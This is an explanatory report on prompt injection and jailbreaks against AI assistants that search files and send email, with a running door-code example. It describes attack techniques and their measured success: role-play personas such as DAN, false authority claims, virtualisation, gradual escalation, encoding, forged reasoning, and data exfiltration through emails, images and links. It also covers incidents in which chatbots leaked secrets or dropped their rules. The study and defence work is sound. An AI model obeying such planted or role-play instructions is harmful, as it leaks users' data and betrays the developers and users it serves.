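# Prompt injection against AI assistants that read documents and send email: jailbreaks, prompt leaking and role-play

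## How an assistant with files and email works, and what can go wrong

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model. The attacker writes text and arranges for the model to read it, so that the model carries out the attacker's task instead of, or alongside, its proper one. Ordinary sentences are enough, so the attacker does not need to break a password or run a malicious program. The danger is greater when the model can also take actions, as in office assistants that search documents and send email. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published a new ranking of risks for applications built on language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), prompt injection came first for the third year in a row, although recorded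 incidents are still fairly few.

Suppose a firm gives its staff an assistant built from a language model and three tools: one searches the firm's files, one reads the user's mailbox, and one sends email from that mailbox. One of the files holds the four-digit code for a door. Most employees aren't allowed to open that file, but the assistant's search covers it, so the developers have instructed the assistant never to reveal the code. It would be safer to keep the file out of the assistant's reach. Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in the Machine*, built a very similar assistant for an experiment, with Google Drive and Gmail as the tools and a four-digit password as the secret.

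### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee wants the firm's hotel limit for business trips, and wants a colleague to have it too.

Before the employee types anything, the software gives the model a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is normally hidden from users. The prompt describes the job, lists the three tools and the details each one needs, and includes the sentence about the door code. The employee then types a request to find the travel policy and email the hotel limit to a colleague.

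The model can only produce text, so it requests the search by writing a short structured string, known as a tool call, such as `{"tool": "search_files", "query": "travel policy"}`. The software around the model runs the search and adds the result, say two pages of travel policy, to the end of the text the model has processed so far. The model runs again on the longer text and produces a call to the email tool, with the colleague's address and a line giving the limit. The software sends the message and adds a confirmation to the text. On the third run, the model writes a sentence telling the employee that the colleague now has the figure, and the loop stops because the output contains no tool call.

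Evertz and colleagues represent this as a growing list. It starts as τ₀ = (system prompt, user message). After n steps it is τₙ = (system prompt, user message, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), where each a is either ordinary language or a tool call with its result. The hotel request has n = 3: a search, an email and a reply. The list is the model's context, meaning all the text it reads at one time, and several people have written parts of it. The developer wrote the system prompt, the employee wrote the request, and someone in the finance department wrote the travel policy with no assistant in mind.

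The model receives all this as a single stream of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Special marker tokens separate the contributions, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user. But Evertz and colleagues point out that no hard boundary enforces that priority. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many weaknesses of these applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, which lets an attacker use a data channel to deliver instructions. If the travel policy had contained a sentence addressed to AI assistants, that sentence would have arrived in the same stream as the employee's request.

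### Where the name comes from

Databases had this problem decades earlier, and programmers call it SQL injection. A carelessly written program inserts whatever a user types directly into a command written in SQL, the language of database queries. Someone who types a fragment of SQL where the program expects a name can then make the database delete a table.

In September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a text from English to French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did so again when Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, and showed that the same trick could make the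 model print its own instructions.

The analogy is limited because SQL injection has a dependable fix. Programmers send the database the command and the user's data separately, and the database never treats the data as a command. Willison at first hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note to the post calling this extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models' current architecture.

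Others had noticed the problem before Willison's post. Preamble privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). It made the report public on 22 September, ten days after Willison's post. Willison (2025) credits the term "prompt injection" to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who asked on 13 May 2022 whether a "prompt-injection attack" on services built around GPT-3 was possible.

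### The main kinds of attack

Goodside typed the attack himself. Prompt injection that comes from the person using the assistant is called *direct injection*. In the office, an employee might type that management has lifted the rule about the door code, then ask for the code. An *indirect injection* is contained in an email, document or web page that the assistant reads later. A stranger could send the firm an email that appears to ask about a delivery but also includes, further down, instructions for any assistant reading it to find the door code and send it to an outside address. The assistant would read those instructions only when an employee asked it to summarize the morning's mail.

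A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to break rules or safety limits that its developers trained or told it to follow. An employee could jailbreak the assistant by falsely claiming that a colleague is trapped behind the door and keeping up the story until the assistant gives the code. A *role-play exploit* is a jailbreak that gives the model a character or a story in which its rules seem not to apply. The employee might ask for a scene, accurate in every detail, in which a caretaker shows a new recruit how to open the door. *Virtualisation* is a form of role-play in which the model simulates a machine, a program or a scene within a scene, and performs the forbidden act inside the simulation. The employee might ask the assistant to imitate a computer terminal, then ask the imaginary terminal to display the file. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* includes an imitation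 terminal among its examples.

*Prompt leaking* means getting a model to disclose its system prompt, or a secret that the prompt contains. In the office, it would expose the sentence about the door code. The employee would learn that a code exists and that the assistant can reach it, but would not get the digits, because they are in a separate file. *Exfiltration* means moving private data to where the attacker can read it, such as by emailing the four digits to the stranger.

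Writers disagree on where jailbreaks end and prompt injections begin. Willison (2024) titled a post "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". By his test, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. On this view, jailbreaks are attempts to get round the safety filters in the model itself. Two months earlier, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison had criticised a previous edition of the NIST taxonomy for treating jailbreaks as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition places both under a broader heading, "direct prompting attacks", for attacks by the main user of a system. According to the trade publication SC Media, OWASP defines prompt injection even more broadly, as any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output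 in unintended ways, which would include nearly every jailbreak.

Willison has a good practical reason for insisting on the difference. A developer who thinks "prompt injection" means coaxing a chatbot into reciting a recipe for napalm may well decide that this is the model vendor's problem, and ignore the stranger's email as well. But the two ideas still overlap. The employee who gets the assistant to reveal the door code has set typed text against the developer's instructions, which is injection by Willison's own test, and has also made the model break a rule. In this report, *prompt injection* is about whose task the model carries out, and *jailbreak* is about whether it breaks a rule, wherever the rule came from, so one piece of text can be both. An email that gets the assistant to forward an employee's calendar to a stranger is an injection but not a jailbreak if nobody ever told the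 assistant to keep calendars private.

### Two attackers and two kinds of harm

The employee has what NIST calls "query access", while the stranger has "resource control", the power to change something the model will read. When the stranger attacks, the person harmed is often the assistant's own user.

The employee sees every reply and can keep trying new wording. The employee also doesn't need a way to get data out of the firm, since the theft is complete once the digits appear on the screen. The stranger has to write the whole attack in advance and may never learn what happened. Evertz and colleagues model this attacker as someone who can plant text in one tool's data before the conversation starts, but cannot touch the model or the system prompt. However, the stranger doesn't need an account or a job at the firm, and can send the same email to a thousand other firms.

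The attacker's gain also varies. Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, which fails when a secret leaks, from integrity, which fails when a system does something other than its intended task. If the stranger's email makes the assistant cancel a meeting or send a client the wrong bank details, the attacker has misused the assistant's tools without learning a secret. If the employee coaxes out the door code, a secret leaks even though the assistant only searched and answered. The email that makes the assistant find the code and send it out does both kinds of damage.

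Misuse of tools is easier to measure than leaks of secrets, because a tester can compare what the assistant did with what the user asked for. Leaks are harder to identify because the same fact can be proper in one message and a breach in another. For example, Evertz and colleagues note that a tax office may need a social security number, but an online shop should not have it. They therefore plant a fixed string s, tell the model to keep it secret, and count a leak whenever s appears in a message that the attacker can observe (s ⊆ aᵢ for some step i). The door code is such a string. This definition misses some leaks, because a model that spelled out the digits as words would pass. They describe the test as a conservative lower bound, since a system that cannot protect a fixed string is unlikely to protect anything subtler.

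They also tried the stranger's attack on their own assistant. The user asked for a summary of the latest email, which contained instructions to find the file and email its contents to the attacker. In 100 attempts on each of two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, the assistant sent the password 198 times. The other two attempts failed because of badly formed tool calls, not refusals. These models date from 2024, so the rate is no guide to current assistants, but the attack shows that a password can leak even when the search and email tools work as designed.

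### Three conditions for data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together could let an attacker steal a user's data. The assistant can access private data, it reads untrusted content (text that an attacker could have written), and it can communicate externally in a way that could send the data out.

The office assistant meets all three conditions, since it can search the firm's files, read incoming mail and send messages. It would meet them even without the file search, because a mailbox already contains private data, anyone who knows the address can send text to it, and the assistant can send mail from it.

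Willison cites many flaws that researchers have reported in named products. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them. These reports are good evidence that the combination is dangerous, but they don't show how often an attack on a given assistant would succeed. The three conditions are also little help with the other cases above, because neither an employee who wants the door code nor a stranger who only wants a meeting cancelled needs a route to the outside world.

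An outgoing channel is any route by which data can leave, including links, images and running code. If the firm turned off outgoing email, the assistant's reply could still include an image whose web address contained the four digits, and the employee's browser would send that address to the stranger's server when it loaded the image. Willison has collected cases of this kind. In one from January 2026, a planted email caused the assistant in the mail program Superhuman to submit the contents of dozens of sensitive messages to an attacker's Google Form through an image address. Superhuman has fixed the flaw.

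An assistant can leak private information just by choosing which links to follow. Anthropic had barred its assistant Claude from opening web addresses it had composed itself, but until mid-2026 Claude could follow links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site of nested links, one for each letter, and Claude spelled out private facts about its user by choosing which to follow. With ten links per page, one for each digit, Claude could have revealed a four-digit door code by following four links. Anthropic then removed Claude's ability to follow links on fetched pages.

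Willison regards the ability to send data out as generally the easiest of the three conditions to remove, and most vendors' fixes have restricted it. Such restrictions take away more of an assistant's usefulness when people use it to send email.

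## Why a model follows instructions it should ignore

### The comparison with SQL injection

Programmers prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, a command with an empty slot for a value such as a customer's name. The database works out the command's structure before it fills the slot, so if someone enters a fragment of SQL, the database only searches for a customer with that name.

Language models have no separate slot for data. A model only predicts the next token from a single stream of text, so developers who train it to favour instructions, or who mark which parts are data, are adding a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C, a technical director at the centre, warns security specialists against treating the two problems as alike. David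 C thinks it very possible that nobody will fully fix prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

The article proposes a different comparison, with a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The office assistant fits this description because it can open the file that contains the door code and the stranger cannot. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage instead. Lists of banned phrases are not enough, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

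This explains why injection is possible at all. It doesn't explain why one planted email works and another fails.

The SQL comparison is also imperfect because a customer's name in a database query is always data, whereas the status of a document depends on what the user asked for. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant to complete the to-do list in a file. The user has authorised the assistant to follow instructions in that file, so an attacker who can edit it needs no injection. In another example, the user asks the assistant to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The page may legitimately determine which of them gets the email, but it may not cause an email to Carol. The paper therefore defines indirect injection by what outside text causes the assistant to do, however the text is phrased.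 One of its injections describes an invented company procedure and doesn't mention ignoring anything. An equivalent of the parameterised query would have to stop the email to Carol while still letting the page determine whether Alice or Bob gets one.

### An attack as a swap of tasks

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, give a formal definition. The user wants a *target task* done, which consists of an instruction sᵗ and some data xᵗ. The application joins the two and passes them to the model f, which returns f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ), where ⊕ means placing one string after another. The attacker has an *injected task*, with its own instruction sᵉ and data xᵉ. Since the attacker cannot touch sᵗ, the attack has to work by replacing the data with a compromised version:

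x̃ = A(xᵗ, sᵉ, xᵉ)

The model now receives sᵗ ⊕ x̃, and the attack succeeds if the model carries out the injected task instead of the target task.

In the office example, sᵗ is the employee's request to summarize the morning's mail, and xᵗ is the mail itself, including the stranger's innocent question about a delivery. The injected instruction sᵉ is to find the door code and send it out, and xᵉ is the stranger's address. The function A is the stranger's method of combining the question, the instruction and the address in one message. In the simplest method, the stranger adds the new task at the end, so x̃ = xᵗ ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ. In other methods, the stranger also puts something before the new task, such as a line break, a sentence dismissing the earlier instructions, or a fake answer suggesting that the first task is finished.

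Liu and colleagues tried these methods with seven language tasks, using each as both target and injected task. They scored GPT-4's performance on the injected task from 0 to 1. Simply adding the task scored 0.62 on average, and the best single trick, the fake answer, scored 0.70, so the tricks added surprisingly little. If GPT-4 had a real barrier between instructions and data, simply adding the task should have scored much lower. These scores are now out of date, as all ten models in the study date from 2023 or earlier.

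The definition fits the stranger better than the employee, who types the request and doesn't need to tamper with anyone's data. Read strictly, it also doesn't cover an assistant that summarizes the mail and sends the door code, because it has done both tasks.

### The instruction hierarchy

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by where they come from. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued that injections succeeded because models often gave a developer's system prompt no more priority than text from users or strangers. They proposed that the system prompt should outrank the user, and the user should outrank tool results such as web pages and emails. The model should still follow lower-ranking instructions that agree with the higher ones. For example, a chatbot that sells cars should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but should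 not sell a car for one dollar because a customer tells it to.

Wallace and colleagues trained the model on instructions that agree and instructions that conflict. For instructions that agree, they split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to write the same poem. For instructions that conflict, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. They treated every instruction in a tool result as a conflict, which is sensible for the stranger's email but not for the to-do list.

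This training makes a model more likely to follow the ranking of instructions, but nothing enforces the ranking. Wallace and colleagues measured large gains in robustness but still expected their models to be vulnerable to powerful attacks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises more serious breaches more heavily.

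Models across the market can still put a user's request above their system prompt. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) audited 363 models and extracted a protected code from the system prompts of 296. Each extraction shows that a model did this at least once, but not how often it would.

But the ranking does have some effect. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), models learn it even from training data that wasn't designed to teach it, because recorded conversations mostly show assistants obeying their system prompts. The paper warns that this training also gives planted text more influence if an attacker can get it labelled as a system or user message.

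### A measure of separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, set out to measure how far a model keeps the two apart. They treat a model g as a function of an instruction s and some data d. They then take a short extra request x, the probe, and compare what happens when it sits in each place:

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures how much the two sets of outputs differ, and E averages that difference over many examples. A model that completely ignored the boundary would behave the same way in both cases and score zero.

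Outsiders cannot calculate this exactly for a commercial model, so Zverev and colleagues use a probe, a request whose answer should contain a known word. In one example, the instruction is to judge the sentiment of a text about a failed product launch, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. If the probe is in the text and the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe instead of treating it as text to analyse. Among examples where the word appears when the probe is an instruction, the practical score is the share where it does not appear when the probe is in the data.

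Over 9,160 examples, nine models' separation scores ranged from 13.3% (Microsoft's Phi-3-mini) to 73.2% (Google's small Gemma-2B). More capable models did not reliably score higher. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, well below the older GPT-3.5 at 56.6%. The researchers suspect that weaker models look better because they struggle to do two tasks at once, while stronger ones do the assigned task and also answer the question about crows.

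Explicit instructions to treat the data as data raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, though GPT-4 had helped write the test, which may have given it an advantage. The average score for the seven other models rose only from 37.5% to 52.6%. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on selected examples, raised that average to 95.5%, but the models then obeyed only 50% of the probes they should have, down from 67.8%.

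The test involved no attacker and only harmless probes, so it is good evidence that the confusion exists without any trickery. It is weaker evidence about documents and email, because the "data" was in the user's message, where models are normally trained to look for requests.

### Role confusion

A low separation score shows that a model acted on text it should only have processed. The model may have identified the text's source correctly and obeyed anyway, or it may have misidentified the source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models misidentify the source because they infer who is speaking from how the text is written, and that this inference overrides the label attached to the text.

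To test this, they built *role probes* (unrelated to Zverev's probes), simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They took ordinary web text and wrapped the same passages in the labels for five roles: system prompt, user, tool result, the model's private reasoning, and its answer. Because the words were identical, a probe could learn only the effect of the label.

They then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the probes gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% when the researchers removed all the labels and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation as user text. The same thing happened with commands in tool results, the case that matters most for an assistant reading email. Across four models, text in the style of a user's message still registered as 76–88% "user" after the researchers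 relabelled it as a tool result.

Ye and colleagues also built an attack that should work only if a model mistakes where a piece of text came from. They added forged reasoning, written in the target model's own style, to harmful requests. Under ordinary attacks, six OpenAI models had complied with at most 4% of such requests. With the forgery, they complied with about 60% on average, and the GPT-5 models, the most resistant, complied with 17–52%. Absurd arguments, such as that a request was acceptable because of the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones. But when another model rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument and remove the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

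In a second experiment, an assistant had to summarize a web page that contained a command to send out a private file. The researchers kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. In some versions, that text stated that the command came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least as user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it registered most.

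The rewriting experiment is the best evidence because it changes the style but keeps the argument. However, a rewrite may alter more than style, and the researchers could probe only four open models of moderate size. The results do not establish their stronger conclusion, that today's defences work by memorising known attacks. The probes could not have learned anything from neutral web text unless labels left some trace inside the model. So labels probably do influence the model, as *When Context Gets Root* holds, but style outweighs them when the two strongly conflict.

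### Two causes of jailbreaks

When an employee talks the assistant into revealing the door code, the model has correctly identified the employee as the user, so confusion about who is speaking can't explain the failure. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes such failures to two features of how developers train models.

The first is *competing objectives*. A model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. One method is to ask the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model complies because the request looks harmless, and a refusal after such an opening would be very unlike its training text. On 32 harmful requests, this worked on GPT-4 22% of the time. The rate fell to 6% when the opening was a plain greeting, so much of the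 effect came from the agreement itself.

*Mismatched generalisation* is the second cause. Models learn their abilities from a vast range of text and their refusals from a much narrower one, so they can do things they have never learned to refuse. Reading Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, is an example. GPT-4 could do this, and it complied with 34% of harmful requests when both the request and the answer were encoded, compared with 3% when the researchers asked plainly. The smaller GPT-3.5 mostly could not understand the encoded requests, which protected it. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not solve the problem, because each new ability needs its own safety training.

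The evidence for the causes is indirect because the researchers could not inspect the models' training, and the models are now long out of date. More recently, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for the second cause from compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist individually.

### Testing the accounts against each other

The lack of a boundary explains why models answered the question about crows. Neither of Wei's causes applies, because the question breaks no rule. But the lack of a boundary does not explain why success fell by five-sixths when the forgeries were rewritten with the same argument and label, a fall that role confusion predicts.

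Mismatched generalisation explains encoded requests better than role confusion does, because a string of Base64 does not sound like a developer or like a model's reasoning. It also suggests that hierarchy training should fail on cases it does not cover, since that is safety training too and can cover only so many. The audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues offers tentative evidence of this. Of its 300 successes (a total that includes four on models added late), 170 involved switching to a language other than English. But the audit recorded the first technique that worked on each model, so English might have worked as well.

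The missing boundary explains why instructions planted in emails and documents can work at all, and role confusion helps to explain which ones succeed. When a user's typed instructions override the developer's, or the model leaks its prompt, the instruction hierarchy has failed, often because the model has learned both to help the user and to keep the secret, and these objectives compete. Role-play fits the competing-objectives explanation best. Wei and colleagues note that popular role-play prompts give dense instructions for playing a character and dictate how the answer must begin. They also found that Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role-play, resisted every role-play attack they tried, but at least one other method worked on each of the 32 requests.

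It is less clear why the invented company procedure from He and colleagues works. The model may internally represent it as text from a user or developer, or it may succeed simply because it looks like part of the task. Nobody has yet tested it with a role probe.

### Whether the weakness can be removed

Most of this evidence shows only that developers have not removed the weakness. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can never prove a fix impossible. Two recent papers attempt to prove that no fix is possible.

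Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a model turns each token into the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. Suppose a detector has to tell from the model's internal numbers whether a piece of text is trusted, and half of all pieces are. The lowest error rate it can reach is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

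where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical patterns and 1 if the patterns never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even a perfect detector would be wrong 5% of the time. Pant and colleagues add that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that decides on tool calls, and that no finite training can cover every way of encoding a message. They conclude that a model of this design cannot *guarantee* that its decisions depend on what a message means and never on how someone has encoded it.

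The proof relies on an overlap that is certain for single words as they enter the model. Pant and colleagues assume that the overlap also holds in the later stages, where the model has taken context into account, and the results on role confusion make this plausible. The theorem gives no failure rate. The property it concerns is also not quite the same as safety from injection. An assistant that obeyed the stranger's email in every possible encoding would satisfy the property perfectly and still send out the door code.

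*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a filter that rewrites prompts before the model sees them cannot at once leave all safe prompts unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly, and make every output safe. If it does the first two, at least one prompt on the border between safe and unsafe must pass through unchanged. The proof does not cover filters that can reject a prompt.

The first theorem does not cover models that process trusted and untrusted text separately and let them meet only under fixed constraints. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) took a step in that direction by rotating the numbers that represent each data token, so that the same word enters the model differently as data and as an instruction. This improved separation, though some attacks still succeeded. The surrounding software sets the rotation, so an outsider cannot forge it by writing in a certain style.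 The lack of a built-in mark distinguishing data from instructions is therefore a design choice that developers can change.

Pant and colleagues also exclude systems in which software outside the model authorises each action. If the firm's mail server blocked every message from the assistant to an outside address, no wording in the stranger's email could get one through, but the rule would not protect against the employee.

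## Role-play and virtualisation: collected jailbreaks and tests of them

An employee who wants the door code can simply talk to the assistant, and people who talk chatbots out of their rules usually do it by pretending. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) sorted jailbreak prompts that ChatGPT users had shared online into ten patterns. (This is a different team from the one that defined an attack as a swap of tasks.) A later version of the study, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2024), reports that 76 of the 78 prompts relied on some kind of pretence.

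The user may give the model a character to play, put the request inside a story, claim authority, or have the model simulate a machine. Of the 78 real prompts, 71% used more than one pattern.

### Characters, stories and false authority

The best-known character is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), a 22-year-old student posted the prompt on Reddit in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. It told ChatGPT to play an AI that had broken free of its rules. In character, ChatGPT offered opinions it normally withheld and named the CIA as President Kennedy's killer. Because ChatGPT's rules don't apply to the character, a refusal becomes a failure to play the part.

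Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked. Others reworded it and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. By February 2023, asking ChatGPT to pretend was no longer enough, and DAN 5.0 added a game. ChatGPT started with 35 points, lost some whenever it dropped the character, and would supposedly cease to exist at zero. Users reported that this worked, although none of them could have carried out the threat. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The Washington Post that the model was only producing a plausible reply to a death threat, in this case a frightened and obedient one. The evidence that these early versions worked consists of screenshots and forum posts, and nobody counted how often the prompts failed.

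In a fictional frame, the model writes a scene that seems to need the forbidden material. In one prompt that Liu and colleagues reproduce, a villain explains a plan to a captured hero, and the villain's topic is the user's real question. They distinguish prompts that change only the setting, where the model still answers a question but as part of a game, from prompts that also change the task. The task might change from answering a question to continuing a text, for example, and the model then produces the forbidden answer as a by-product. The researchers classified the prompts by their wording and did not look inside the models to see whether the two kinds work differently.

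A jailbreak can also rely on a claim of authority, without a story. The user makes a false claim that seems to satisfy the rules or suspend them, such as being a manager or having switched the model into an unrestricted "developer mode". Liu and colleagues call this "privilege escalation", the security term for an intruder gaining an administrator's rights. An operating system keeps a record of who has those rights and checks it, but in a conversation the claim is only text, and the model has to judge whether it is true.

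### Virtualisation

Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, took the idea of virtualisation from computer security. A virtual machine is a program that imitates a whole computer. Attackers have used virtual machines to run hostile instructions where a system's defences do not expect them. The paper cites an attack on iPhones that hid a virtual machine inside an image.

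In their version for language models, the attacker builds an imaginary scene over several messages and makes the real request only when the scene is in place, just as a virtual machine has to start up before it can run anything. In one of their examples, the attacker introduces a character in a novel in the first message and establishes what the character does at work in the second. The attacker asks for something harmful only in the third message, a fraudulent email that the character is about to write.

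The researchers tested virtualisation against OpenAI's defences in 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product endorsements. They counted an attempt as successful if the prompt passed the input filter and the reply passed the output filter and was not useless. Virtualisation succeeded in all 25 scenarios.

Thirteen of the 25 scenarios also succeeded with no attack, including every scam and every product endorsement, so the useful result is that virtualisation worked in the 12 that OpenAI had blocked. The researchers wrote each prompt themselves and took up to nine attempts to get it right. The result therefore shows what a persistent person could achieve in early 2023, but is little evidence of how often a first try would have worked. OpenAI blocked many of the exact prompts after the team reported them, but modified versions still worked.

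Kang and colleagues argue that a filter that reads only the prompt will always have limits. A model that can store values, follow steps in order and choose between branches behaves rather like a program, and no general method can predict what a program will do without running it. This is an analogy, not a proof, because the mathematical result is about programs that might run forever, whereas a chatbot's reply always ends and a provider can inspect it once the model has answered.

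Kang and colleagues note that a virtual machine can do harm only if it can interact with the real system underneath. This part of the comparison matters more for an assistant with tools. A plain chatbot that imitates a computer terminal can only make up the contents of a file, while the office assistant can fetch the real contents.

### The door code in a story

Suppose the firm changes its rule so that the assistant may give the door code only to managers. The employee is not a manager.

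If an assistant is told to give a code only to certain people, an employee could claim to be one of them. If the assistant accepts the claim, it follows the rule correctly but still gives the code to the wrong person. A more capable model would not necessarily do better, because its only information about the person is what they type. The firm can reduce this risk by having its software supply the logged-in user's identity and job, so that the assistant can check the claim.

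The employee can use a story to get around the rule without making any false claim. The employee asks for a training scene in which a manager shows a new manager how to open the door, and asks that the details match the real building. Everyone in the scene who learns the code is entitled to it. The rule fails when the model applies "managers only" to the characters instead of to the employee who will read the scene.

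But unlike the villain's speech, this attack works only if the assistant retrieves the real door code. Instructions for making a poison are as dangerous in a novel as in a manual, whereas a story about a door needs only four plausible digits, which the model can invent without revealing anything. To get the real code, the employee has to tie the story to the real building closely enough that the assistant calls its search tool, opens the file and copies the digits into the dialogue.

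The search is therefore a good place to stop the attack. The software that runs it can check who has logged in and refuse to open the file without deciding whether a scene is fiction. If the developer has pasted the code into the system prompt, no search takes place and protecting the code depends entirely on the model's judgement.

The employee could also approach the code gradually. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a technique called Crescendo, which starts with an innocuous message and escalates in small steps, relying on the model's tendency to continue a conversation the way it has been going. Safety measures that examine each message separately can miss this. The employee might first ask for a harmless scene about somebody's first day at work and not mention the door until much later, when much of the context would be the assistant's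 own helpful replies.

### A car for one dollar

In 2023, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, got its chatbot to abandon its role in several of these ways. The software company Fullpath had built the chatbot on ChatGPT to answer car shoppers' questions. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) traces the episode to Chris White, a software engineer, who asked the chatbot to write a computer program. White used no trick and the chatbot complied at once, so it would leave its role even without an attack.

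Other people joined in as screenshots spread. The Decoder reported that Colin Fraser posed as a manager at the dealership and told the chatbot what deal to offer. The chatbot cut the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and added a weekend at a luxury resort. Chris Bakke told the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and gave it the words to use. It then accepted one dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe and called the offer legally binding, though according to Business Insider it was not. When the dealership added a safeguard, another user got past it by posing as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

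The two impostors used the same tactic as the employee who claims to be a manager. Bakke's attack was closer to simply overriding the instructions, and dictating the answer helped it work.

Fullpath shut the chatbot down on that site. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, told Business Insider that failed attempts far outnumbered successful ones, and the reporter saw logs in which the chatbot often refused. But in a statement quoted in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot*, Fullpath said it had thwarted every one of more than 3,000 attempts. The screenshots contradict this, unless Fullpath meant only attempts to obtain the dealership's data, which it said the chatbot never shared.

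A few successes among thousands of attempts would be a low rate, but a low rate did not protect the dealership, because people could keep trying for hours and needed to succeed only once. The same is true of the employee. The dealership suffered little more than embarrassment, but an assistant with an email tool could have sent the one-dollar offer to a customer in writing.

### What users shared, and how well it worked

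Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) assembled a much larger collection in *Do Anything Now*. They gathered 15,140 prompts, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. They classed 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly by relying on users' labels. Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, though 28 kept revising theirs for more than 100 days.

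The researchers then sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups by similarity of wording and studied the 11 groups that contained at least nine prompts. The oldest and most widespread group contained the original DAN and its close variants. Prompts in the "Advanced" group combined an order to ignore earlier instructions with a claim that developer mode was on. Prompts in another group told ChatGPT to play two characters, one of whom always contradicted the other, and those in a further group used virtualisation.

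Most of the jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. A filter that blocked role-play in general would therefore mostly inconvenience people who were doing nothing wrong.

To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues took 390 questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, and combined them with five prompts from each of the 11 groups. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both answered 68.5% of the time on average, and the best single prompt got an answer almost every time. But even without a jailbreak prompt, GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions and GPT-4 answered 44%.

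The rates behind these averages varied widely by topic, and the jailbreaks made the most difference where the model often refused plain questions. GPT-3.5 answered 5% of the plain questions about illegal activity and 52% of those with a jailbreak. On political lobbying, it answered 97% of the plain questions but 90% of those with a jailbreak, partly because the model, when playing some of the characters, refused to do anything outside the part.

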